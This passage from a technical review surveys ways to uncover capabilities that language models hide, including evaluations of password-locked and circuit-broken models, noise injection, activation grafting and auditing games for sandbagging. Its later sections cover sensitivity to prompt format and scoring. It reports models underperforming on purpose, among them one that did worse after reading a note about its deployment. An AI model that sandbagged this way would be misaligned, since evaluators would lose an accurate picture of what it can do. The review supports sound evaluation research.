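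In one check, training the locked model on the *weak* model's answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks, although it should have changed nothing. Fine-tuning can therefore raise accuracy even when the demonstrations are poor.

### A lock that resists

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a tougher kind they call circuit-broken. They built the circuit-broken models by training password-locked models so that their internal representations, as well as their answers, differ when the password is missing. Testing on these models shows whether an elicitation method still works when the lock has disrupted the model's intermediate computation.

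On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning brought out the ability in the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues found that combining methods helped, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access.

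Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, later ran several methods on the base and instruction-tuned ("instruct") Mistral models from that study. The figures are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly without the password:

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
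|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adding noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Training selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

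These are raw accuracies, and Niyigaba and colleagues don't give the locked and unlocked scores needed to convert them to recovery. The methods can still be compared within each column. Five worked examples and a prewritten opening (a phrase that commits the model to giving the correct answer) look equally good on the locked base model, but their accuracies differ by 34 points on the circuit-broken base model. An evaluator who tested them only on the ordinary lock would have no reason to prefer either.

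Prompting clearly beats fine-tuning on both password-locked models in the table, which also seems to contradict the advice to fine-tune. The difference is probably due to the amount of data. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main experiments, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to recover most of the hidden performance on MMLU. Results from so few demonstrations also vary widely. Across five runs, full fine-tuning of the locked base model had a standard deviation of 17 points. The claim that fine-tuning recovers the ability therefore applies only when there is enough good data, and a low score after a small run is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

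### Changing the model from inside

Some newer methods need few demonstrations or none. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) add random noise to a model's weights in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. ("Sandbagging" means deliberate underperformance.) Noise normally makes a model worse, but it may damage the tendency to underperform before it damages the hidden ability.

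They tried about 100 noise levels with five random draws each, then divided the best score by the score without noise. For models working normally, this ratio averaged between 1.00 and 1.14, depending on the model and test. For models that a prompt or a lock caused to underperform, it averaged between 1.18 and 10.3. A simple classifier given only the ratio distinguished the two groups with 96.2% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on.

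A large ratio doesn't necessarily mean high recovery. The ratio of 10.3 came from Phi-3-medium on grade-school science questions, under a prompt telling it to answer wrongly. No score can exceed 100%, so the starting score must have been around 10% or lower. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, which is at least 2.5 times as high.

Tice and colleagues neither altered Mistral Large nor told it to fail, but it was given a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well on arithmetic. It then got 66.6% on 30 problems. Two of some 500 noisy versions got all 30 right. Luck is a poor explanation even with that many versions, because a model with a two-in-three chance on each problem would get all 30 right about five times in a million.

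Noise has done poorly in later tests on password-locked models. Tice and colleagues reported ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 on the two they tried, but noise came last in every column of the table above. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that noise recovered at most 3% of the gap on any of eleven locked models. A big improvement under noise is still worth investigating, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a model has no hidden capability.

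Le, Tan and Williams-King propose a more targeted change, which they call reference grafting. They record a model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, and find a direction along which the two differ. They then set the activity along that direction to its honest value at a few layers. On the eleven locked models, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reference grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning.

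They argue that steering failed in the earlier study because the lock works like a threshold. In one small model, accuracy stayed low until the internal value had moved about 60% of the way from its locked to its honest setting, then rose steeply. Moving it a third of the way would have recovered almost nothing. A small measured effect can therefore hide a large one, as with Kaplan's medical doses.

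Grafting did less well outside those eleven models:

| Model and task | Recovery by grafting |
|---|---|
| Hofstätter and colleagues' two locked Mistral models, multiple choice | 94% and 99% |
| Their locked Gemma-2-9B, multiple choice | 44% |
| Three locked models specialised in code, programming | 92% to 105% |
| Locked Qwen3-4B, a general model, programming | 39% |
| Circuit-broken model built by Le and colleagues, multiple choice | −11% |
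| Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken model, coherent answers only | 35% |

Le and colleagues would have reported 89% in the last row if they had scored only the model's preferred answer letter. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent. Scoring a single letter can therefore overestimate recovery. Scoring rules can also lead an evaluator to underestimate a model's arithmetic, as when they require four hash signs.

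The main problem with the high figures is that the honest recordings came from running the locked model with its password. An evaluator who has the password doesn't need an elicitation method. Le and colleagues acknowledge that grafting doesn't solve this, but they reply that two to five pairs of recordings were enough and that these can come from a harmless subject. Recordings of the unlocked model answering grade-school science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. When they built the reference without any password, which is closest to an outside evaluator's real position, recovery fell to about 28%.

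The multiple-choice locks may also have been easy to reverse. The gap between locked and unlocked scores was 77 to 98 points, so the locked models scored at most 23%, and three of them at most 4%, compared with about 25% for guessing. A model that scores 4% evidently still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so grafting only has to stop it avoiding the right ones. When a lock imitates a weak model, as Greenblatt and colleagues' locks do, the right answer may not already be available inside the model.

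Niyigaba and colleagues study attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. They compare which heads' activity varies together when a model is honest and when a prompt tells it to underperform, then switch off the heads that lose the most connections to their usual group. This raised Mistral-24B's MMLU accuracy under such a prompt from 24% to 53%, while switching off randomly chosen heads gave 22%. Across four models, honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points. Using four demonstrations to train small adjustments to the selected heads raised accuracy to 71%. Full fine-tuning on four demonstrations reached 68%, and its results varied more than three times as much between runs.

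For the password-locked and circuit-broken models, they didn't use the password. Instead, they treated the model's behaviour after a prewritten opening as a stand-in for honesty, which is a fairer test than Le and colleagues' main one. Switching off heads then added at most half a point to what the opening achieved alone. Training the heads did help on the circuit-broken instruct model, where it reached 39% and no other method exceeded 34%. On the password-locked base model, five worked examples did better than training the heads.

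### Gains where nothing is hidden

A method that raises every model's score would do well on recovery but wouldn't show which models hide something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested detection in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute with collaborators from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two locked with passwords and three that hid nothing. A second team, without the passwords, had to work out which were locked. The first team also trained odd habits into some of the models, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

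Using mainly prompts and transcripts, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and cleared Cedar, a locked model that had learned to imitate a smaller Llama model. Trying different prompts improved Cedar's scores less than those of some harmless models. Even unrelated prompts, which included Bible verses, sometimes improved harmless models' scores. Different harmless models responded to different prompts, so comparing each suspect with one trusted model didn't correct for these gains.

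In a second phase, the team could fine-tune the models on demonstrations. One correct demonstration per task was enough to expose Cedar, but the team still got only two models right, partly because it ran out of time. Taylor and colleagues later found that a single demonstration would have raised the other locked model's score too. The same training raised a harmless model's score by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the plain Llama-3.1-8B's score by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, it raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, because the opponent always plays the same way, so a model can win by copying the demonstrated moves.

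These gains are false alarms for an auditor looking for deliberate concealment, but some of them may be what someone measuring how much a prompt hides is looking for. Llama-3.1-8B gained the same 10 points on reasoning when its one demonstration was of a coding task. A single coding transcript is very unlikely to have taught it to reason, so part of the gain may reflect an ability that the original prompt didn't bring out. The 10 points are probably an overestimate, because the team trained for many passes and kept the version with the best score.

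Oak, the second locked model, shows that fine-tuning can raise a score by more than the lock lowered it. Oak underperformed only on security exercises, and only when the prompt listed the available tools with the usual four-space indentation. Two-space indentation, the password, raised its score by 13 points, but fine-tuning on one demonstration raised it by about 35. Recovery by the formula is 35 / 13, or 2.7. At least 22 of those 35 points lie outside the gap measured with the password, and training may have taught the model something about the exercises or removed some other obstacle. If the auditors hadn't known about the indentation, they could have mistaken all 35 points for hidden ability. Evaluators who use fine-tuning as the reference condition for an ordinary prompt run the same risk, and they usually have no password to check the result against.

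### From trained locks to ordinary prompts

These results may not carry over to a model that does badly because of an awkward answer format or a long irrelevant document. Researchers generally find that fine-tuning makes shallow changes, so a lock produced by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this concern on small models that had to apply sequences of simple functions. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it through fine-tuning. All of them could still be unlocked with few demonstrations, which Greenblatt and colleagues take as support for their main results. This is reasonable support, but the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was artificial.

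They also concede that the abilities they hid may be easier to elicit than naturally hidden ones, because they specifically trained the strong behaviour before locking it. A model that does badly under a strange format may never have had such training.

In other respects, suppression by format should be easier to reverse. A better layout may remove it without any training, whereas a password lock is designed so that nobody will guess the prompt that opens it. Oak's trigger was a detail of format, and Greenblatt and colleagues got similar results when the trigger was the layout of questions and answers instead of a password. So fine-tuning can remove a loss that depends on format. But in both cases, researchers had trained the model to depend on format.

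There is some direct evidence that different kinds of suppression work differently inside a model. Le and colleagues took the direction that distinguishes honest answers from deliberately wrong ones under a prompt, and applied it to password-locked models. It recovered about 0% of the gap, although directions fitted on one subject worked well on another subject with the same kind of lock. Niyigaba and colleagues see a loss of connections in underperforming models, but ordinary prompt changes, such as a persona or advice to compare the options carefully, didn't produce it in the two models tested. Those prompts weren't chosen to lower accuracy, so the result doesn't show what suppression by format looks like internally. But it gives no reason to expect that the attention heads that matter for deliberate failure also matter for a confusing layout.

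Another reply is to create underperformance in more natural ways. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to fail whenever the wording suggested an evaluation, with no password. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap, but when the model wrote its answers freely, grafting failed to restore fluent, correct answers in three of four runs. Tice and colleagues point to Mistral Large and the developer's note, but acknowledge that this is their only such case. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform to pursue a goal of their own. They still recommend that, for now, developers fine-tune models on the task being evaluated to remove any underperformance.

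High recovery on planted cases is even weaker evidence about cases that nobody planted. Suppose a method succeeds on all eleven locked models it is tested on. If those were a random sample of the models an evaluator will meet, the true failure rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. But they aren't a random sample, because all eleven are locked with passwords. A method that recovers capabilities hidden by passwords but not those hidden by bad formatting would still get a perfect score.

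With five worked examples in the prompt, the Mistral models trained with circuit breaking to hide a capability still scored within a few points of guessing, even though one of them could score 61% with a different prompt. So if adding five examples doesn't change a model's score, the model may still be able to do better with another prompt.

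## Comparing scores across many prompts

The simplest way to look for hidden ability is to ask the same questions in several ways. If a model scores 55% under one prompt and 70% under another with the same meaning, and chance can't explain the difference, then the worse prompt hides at least 15 points. The comparison needs no training, password or access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can run it on any model they can query. They have to decide which prompts to compare, keep the comparison within budget, and separate real differences from chance.

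### Searching for the best and worst format

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues built a tool for this called FormatSpread. It starts from a hand-written grammar of prompt formats. A format is a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Two formats are equivalent if they differ only in separators, spacing, capital letters or how they number the options. Changing "Passage:" to "PASSAGE -" gives an equivalent format, but changing it to "Text:" doesn't, because that changes the descriptor.

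The *spread* is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 evaluations, so FormatSpread uses a search method called Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. In each round, it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution. Formats that do badly soon stop getting questions, while those with few results are still tested occasionally. Half the evaluations go to finding the best format this way, and the other half to finding the worst. With 51,200 evaluations, the search came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when every format got the same number of questions.

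Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the median spread in accuracy across prompt formats was 7.5 points, and a few tasks had spreads above 70. In one task with four possible labels, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the 4% would fit a model that nearly always gave the same rare label. An "N/A" input can expose this kind of bias.

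The 7.5-point median comes from only ten formats per task. Doubling that to 20 would widen the spread by at least 5 points in about 17% of tasks. With 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Because testing more formats can widen the spread, a reported spread means little without the number of formats tested.

Which formats work best also varies by model. When one model did better with format A than with format B, a second model also did better with A only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this inconsistency must be noise, because many pairs of formats have almost the same accuracy. But noise is a less likely explanation for reversals in which model scores higher. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse their order by at least 2 points,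 and in 76% of these reversals both differences were statistically significant. So no format is good enough across models to be the reference condition for all of them, and a leaderboard that fixes one format will suppress some models' scores more than others.

### Estimating the whole distribution

Most people who write a prompt will get a score somewhere between those of the best and worst formats. PromptEval (Polo et al.) estimates how a model's scores are distributed over a given pool of templates. The median is the score for a typical template, and the 5% quantile is what an unlucky user might get.

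Calculating this distribution exactly would mean testing every template on every question. PromptEval instead tests a small sample of the pairs and fits a formula to the results:

P(correct) = sigmoid(prompt effect − question difficulty)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts a logit back into a probability. If a template has an effect of 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for a question of difficulty 2. With a template whose effect is 0, the chances fall to 50% and 12%. Educational testers call this the Rasch model, with a student's ability in place of the prompt effect. It allows templates to be compared even when they were tested on different questions. If one template was tested on harder questions, the fit attributes part of its low score to the questions.

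PromptEval samples templates and questions evenly. At each step, it picks a template with the fewest results so far and pairs it with a question not yet tested with that template, again preferring questions with the fewest results. After the fit, it estimates each template's score by combining the results on tested questions with predicted probabilities for the rest.

On MMLU, this gave accurate quantiles over 100 templates with about as many evaluations as two ordinary runs. The model answers only about 2% of the questions with each template, and the formula predicts the results for the other 98%. The fit improved when the formula also used information about each template's text. Extreme quantiles needed more evaluations than the median. The formula also assumes that a better template adds the same number of logits on every question. This assumption is tested in a later section.

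Polo and colleagues interpret the 95% quantile as the performance an expert prompt engineer could achieve. Suppose a model scores 62% with the default template and its 95% quantile is 70%. The default then hides 8 points, or 0.36 logits. The 95% quantile is a sensible reference condition, and a single lucky template affects it less than it affects the maximum.

However, the quantile depends on the pool as well as the model. If an evaluator adds 100 poor templates to 100 good ones, the old 90% quantile becomes the new 95% quantile, although the model hasn't changed. A pool of 100 layouts for one instruction also leaves out the work a real expert would do, which includes writing new prompts, adding worked examples and revising the instructions after reading the model's mistakes. The 95% quantile is therefore best treated as a lower bound on latent capability, measured using only the templates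 in the pool.

### One question in many wordings

FormatSpread and PromptEval apply each template to a whole test, whereas *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) rewords each question separately. It defines a question's *accessibility*, A, as the probability that the model answers correctly when the question's wording is drawn at random from a set of equivalents. If a model answers "What is the capital of France?" correctly in six of eight wordings, the question's estimated accessibility is 0.75.

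They derive two measures from the accessibilities of all the questions in a test. Access@k is the chance that at least one of k random wordings succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all k do:

Access@k = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Reliable@k = average of A^k

Two models with the same average can differ greatly on these measures:

| | Answers 60% of questions in every wording and the rest in none | Answers every question in 60% of wordings |
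|---|---|---|
| Average accessibility | 60% | 60% |
| Access@5 | 60% | 99% |
| Reliable@5 | 60% | 8% |

Of the two scores, Access@5 comes closer to measuring latent capability, with a limit of five wordings per question. Reliable@5 matters more to someone who will ask once and can't check the answer.

Putting an estimated accessibility directly into these formulas gives a biased result. With six successes in eight wordings, the estimate is 0.75, and 0.75^5 gives a Reliable@5 of 24%. Faghih and colleagues instead consider every way of choosing five of the eight wordings and calculate the fraction that contain only successes. This gives an unbiased estimate of 6 out of 56, or 11%.

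GPT-4.1-mini wrote the wordings, and two other models checked that each one kept the original meaning. Human annotators agreed with those checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined. Across more than twenty models, the median share of questions that a model answered correctly in some wordings but not others was 55% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU. It was 20% to 24% on two mathematics tests and a test of using software tools. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, it was 6%, because the models failed most questions in every wording.

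A model can also give different answers to the same wording, so some of these mixed results might not come from the wording. To check this, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, answers from Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, disagreed about 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Different wordings produced more disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of SimpleQA right, which left almost no room for disagreement. Wording therefore has an effect, but in the Qwen example more than a third of the disagreement would have occurred without any rewording.

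Guessing also produces mixed results, and this control doesn't remove them. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, with a fresh guess for each wording. Over eight wordings, 90% of the guessed questions will have both successes and failures, so 36% of the whole test will look sensitive to wording, which is almost the same as the median for MMLU. Guessing inflates Access@5 as it does pass@k, and a model that guessed every answer on a four-option test would score 76%. The 20% to 24% on mathematics is better evidence of hidden ability, because a model rarely guesses the answer to a word problem.

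Faghih and colleagues also report that, among models with nearly equal average accessibility, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked about half of the pairs in opposite orders. The size of these reversals matters more than their number, because equal averages can themselves produce opposite orders. For k = 2, the two measures always add up to twice the average, so if two models have the same average, the one that leads on one measure must trail on the other. Both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs. The largest reversal was between LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B on MMLU. Their averages were within 0.1 points, but LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

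### Why the best score is too high

Suppose an evaluator writes 50 equally good prompts, so that the model's true accuracy is 70% under each. She tests each prompt on its own set of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is about 4.6 points, so on average the highest of the 50 scores will be about 80% and the lowest about 59%. She would find a spread of about 20 points and conclude that a typical prompt hides about 10 points of accuracy, although no prompt hides anything relative to the others.

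Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The prompt with the best score is probably one that had good luck, and the luck won't return on new questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for a related case, in which a system proposes changes to itself and keeps the one that tests best. Leaving out errors that affect all the candidates equally, it comes to

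expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. κ is the average value of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.25 for 50. In the example, none of the differences are real, so h² is 0 and the overstatement is 4.6 × 2.25, or about 10 points.

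Real differences between the prompts reduce the overstatement but don't remove it. If the true accuracies also vary with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, then h² is 0.5 and the measured scores have a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The best prompt will score about 85%, but its true accuracy will be about 77%. Adding questions helps more than removing prompts. With 1,000 questions per prompt instead of 100, the overstatement in the original example falls from 10 points to about 3.

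*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) gives a real example of a spread between prompts that disappeared on a larger set of questions. The study tested eight models on questions from the American law school admission test, using three prompts: a bare question, a detailed method with an expert persona, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. On one test of 77 questions, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 53%, 60% and 70%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). On 1,037 questions from other tests, the same model scored 63%, 62% and 63%.

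Evaluators usually give every prompt the same questions, as Ku did. This reduces the bias, because an easy set of questions raises all the scores together, but it doesn't eliminate it. Polo and colleagues found an average gap of about 10 points between the best and worst of 100 templates within an MMLU subject, and a subject has about 250 questions on average. If all 100 templates were equally good but any two disagreed at random on 10% of the questions, the best and worst would still be about 7 points apart. Much of the measured gap may therefore not carry over to new questions on the same subject. Consistent with this, Polo and colleagues found relatively small gaps when they averaged over all 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model with every template.

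The remedy is to choose the prompt on one half of the data and score it on the other. In the first example, the evaluator would test each of her 50 prompts on 50 questions and pick the best, which would seem to score about 84%. On the other 50 questions, it would average 70%, the correct figure. The split is needed because the researcher's choice of prompt adapts to the data. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out, the split isn't there to stop the model from learning the questions, since the model doesn't change.

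A score from 50 questions has a standard error of 6.5 points, so it is too imprecise to be much use. If more questions are available, the researcher should use them to test only the highest-scoring prompt and the default prompt. She should test both on the same questions, since the difference in their accuracy is the suppression she wants to estimate. With 1,000 new questions, the 95% interval for the highest-scoring prompt's accuracy is about 3 points either way.

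The new score is a fair estimate for the prompt she chose, but it can be too low for the best prompt in the pool, because she may have picked the wrong one. Underestimating is the safer error. Apart from ordinary sampling error, a held-out score is still a lower bound on what the model can do, whereas the best score from the search can be higher than any score the model could repeat.

When data is scarce, the evaluator can split it many times and average the results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a version called SIREN. An automatic search first produces a shortlist of prompts, which then stays fixed. SIREN repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions at random. In each split, it uses one part to weight the prompts, giving higher-scoring prompts more weight, and the other to measure the accuracy of the weighted mixture. In tests with eleven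 open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they found that reporting the winning prompt's own score could overstate its accuracy enough to change the conclusion about whether to use the tuned prompt.

In its main experiments, SIREN computes something close to a plain average over the shortlisted prompts, which will usually be lower than the best prompt's accuracy. This matters when measuring suppression. The weights are proportional to exp(score/τ), with scores between 0 and 1 and τ set to 1, so a prompt that scores 80% gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 70%. With τ = 0.01, it would get about 22,000 times the weight. But SIREN's confidence intervals assume that the weights change smoothly with the scores, which is a poor approximation when a tiny difference in score can change which prompt gets nearly all the weight.

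### Generalising from a few prompts

Holding out questions corrects for luck in the questions, but the prompts are also a sample. In 1964 Coleman described a thought experiment that Clark developed in 1973. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. An experimenter picks a fixed list of each, tests many people and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. A colleague picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results may hold up with new participants, since some words are easier, but neither is evidence about nouns and verbs in general. Clark called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the experimenters treat their words as if any others would have given the same result.

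Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) showed in *Can We Count on LLMs?* that evaluations of language models can contain the same mistake. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to count how often a word appeared in a random list of two words, using 500 lists for each condition. The original prompt was "How many times does 'mango' appear in this list", followed by the list. The reworded prompt put the list before the question.

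| Length of list | Mango and peach, original prompt | Mango and peach, reworded | Airedale and aspidistra, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 7.6% |

With 500 lists, the usual 95% interval around the 48.2% score is about 4 points either way. That interval is correct for new lists of mangoes and peaches under the same prompt, but it is far too narrow for judging how well GPT-4 could count to 20, because putting the list first moved the score by 28 points. Ball and colleagues therefore describe the usual margin of error as only a lower bound on the real one.

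An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the prompts she tested has to treat them as a random sample and calculate the uncertainty from the variation between them. Suppose she tests ten prompts on a very large number of questions, and their scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the average is 8/√10, or about 2.5 points, and the 95% interval is almost 6 points either way. She can narrow that interval by testing more prompts, but not by asking more questions.

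This calculation assumes that the prompts are a random sample, but nobody has a list of all reasonable prompts to sample from. Rewordings written by a language model probably resemble each other more than real users' rewordings do. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that their wordings approximate real phrasings but weren't sampled from them. So the interval describes prompts produced the same way as the tested ones, and evaluators should say how they produced their prompts.

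### How sensitive recent models are

The largest spreads come from models that are now old. For recent models, the evidence at first seems to conflict.

Ku found that average scores barely depended on the prompt. On the 1,037 questions, none of the eight models he tested differed significantly between the three prompts. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Equivalence tests on these two models all ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between prompts.

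Near the ceiling, however, a two-point change in score is large in logits. A fall from 98.8% to 96.8% is a drop of 1.0. Ku's tests therefore can't rule out that a prompt makes the questions considerably harder for GPT-5 while lowering its score by less than 2 points. The two small distilled models are more informative because they scored around 60%, where the same change in difficulty would move the score much more. Their averages varied by at most 1.5 points between prompts, though the data weren't precise enough to establish equivalence. All eight models also reason before they answer, even when the prompt asks for a single letter, so a prompt has less influence over how they reach the answer. When Ku switched the reasoning off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy fell by up to 8 points, much more than any change of prompt had lowered it.

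Studies of individual questions still find a lot of sensitivity. Faghih and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.4-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2026, and found that reasoning didn't consistently help. When they turned it on in six sizes of Qwen3, the share of grade-school arithmetic questions answered correctly in every wording rose faster than accuracy, but on MMLU that share fell by 10.9 points and average accuracy fell by 3.0.

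These findings can all be true, because changes on individual questions may cancel out in the average. Suppose a model scores 70% under each of two prompts, but answers 5% of the questions correctly only under the first prompt and another 5% only under the second. The averages would show no suppression, yet the model answers 75% of the questions correctly under at least one of the prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) measured this cancellation in four models from two families. A single template was rarely the best or worst on every question. On average, 54% of the variability on individual questions came from the interaction between template and question, meaning that a template helped on some questions and hurt on others.

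In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that sensitivity falls as performance rises. They gave Qwen-plus 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, and another model graded the responses from 1 to 100. The higher an instruction's average grade, the less its grades varied across versions (R² = 0.70). Part of this relation is unavoidable, since an average close to 100 leaves little room for variation. Some versions also changed more than the wording, by adding unrelated background or making the request vaguer. The study is therefore weak evidence that better models are less sensitive for any reason other than the upper limit on grades.

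For strong reasoning models on standard multiple-choice tests, switching between sensible prompts seems to change the average score by a point or two at most. For smaller models, results change with the wording on a fifth or more of the questions in several common tests, though part of that is sampling noise and guessing. None of these studies tested a recent frontier model with many prompts on questions hard enough to keep it well below a perfect score, which is the case evaluators would most want to know about.

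### What every tested prompt hides

Comparing scores across prompts shows how much more one prompt hides than another, but not how much either hides in total. If one prompt hides 20 points and another hides 12, their scores differ by 8. They would also differ by 8 if the first prompt hid 8 points and the second hid none. Asking more questions wouldn't reveal the 12 points that both prompts hide in the first case.

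A small spread in scores can mean that the prompts hide little or that they all hide about the same amount. The second is likely when the prompts share a feature that nobody thought to vary. If a hundred layouts all require the answer after four hash signs, a base model that never writes those signs will fail on every one. An evaluator who compared prompts for GPT-5 only with its reasoning switched off might have found them equally good, and would have missed the points that reasoning adds. In a real case, the circuit-broken instruct version of Mistral scored near chance under both kinds of prompt and improved clearly only after training.

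Comparing prompts that differ in more ways, such as layout, examples, answer length and whether the model may reason first, makes it less likely that they all miss the same ability, but can't rule it out. Planted facts can reveal some of what the comparison misses. If each of fifty prompts recovers only 60% of the planted facts, then all fifty hide some of what the model can do, even if their scores on the ordinary benchmark are identical.

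## Answer format and scoring

Using fifty different prompts can still fail to reveal an ability if the same scorer marks all the answers. When a prompt requires a specific answer format, a model can lose points in two ways. In a *scoring loss*, the model gives a right answer that the scorer doesn't credit. In a *format loss*, the format requirement leads the model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right.

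Suppose a model answers 100 questions under a prompt that asks for the final answer inside a tag:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in format | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Reply out of format | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All replies | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and scores 45% because the scorer counts only right answers in the correct format. If a person reading every reply would count 65 right answers, the scoring loss is 20 points. Measuring the format loss requires running the same questions again without a required format. If a person would count 80 right answers in those replies, the format loss is another 15 points. The total suppression is then 35 points, relative to free replies marked by a person. In logits, the two losses are almost equal (0.82 for scoring and 0.77 for format).

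### Estimating accuracy from well-formed replies

Reading every reply is slow, so Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, proposed a shortcut. They distinguish a systematic score, which counts a right answer only if the reply follows the format, from a true score, which counts every right answer. In the example these are 45% and 65%. They estimate the true score from the systematic one:

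estimated true score = systematic score / share of replies in format

Here that is 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%, which is the accuracy among well-formed replies. It is 10 points too high because the model got only half of the badly formed replies right.

This can happen when well-formed replies come from easier questions. Suppose 30 of the 100 questions are easy, and the model always answers them correctly and in the right format. It follows the format on 30 of the other 70, and gets half of those 70 right whether or not it follows the format. These counts produce the numbers in the table. The easy questions make up 30% of the test but half of the well-formed replies, so the estimate gives them too much weight.

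Asking more questions wouldn't correct this overestimate. Do and colleagues call an estimate reliable when its margin of error is within 5 points, but they calculate that margin as if the well-formed replies were a random sample of all replies. With 1,000 replies in the same proportions, the estimate would easily meet their criterion and still be 10 points too high.

One of their own results looks like a failure of the correction. On multiple-choice questions, Mistral-7B's estimated accuracy averaged 59% when it had to reply with the letter of an option and 4% when it had to reply with the option's text. The 4% is probably so low because few of the model's replies passed the format check, and the formula gives zero when none do. Guessing would score at least 25%, and writing "Paris" instead of "B" is unlikely to have made the model so much worse than that.

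An evaluator who reads none of the 40 badly formed replies in the example knows only that the true accuracy is between 45% and 85%. Reading a random 20 of them would narrow the range to about 6 points either side of her estimate. She can also try to increase the share of replies that follow the format, since the estimate approaches the true score as compliance approaches 100%. Do and colleagues tried adding worked examples, repeating the format instruction and fine-tuning. These methods cut the standard deviation of ChatGPT's MMLU scores from 15.3 points to 0.8 across seven ways of marking off the answer.

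### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scorer

Scoring errors can make a model look more sensitive to its prompt than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored most answers twice, once with a conventional automatic method and once with another language model that judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

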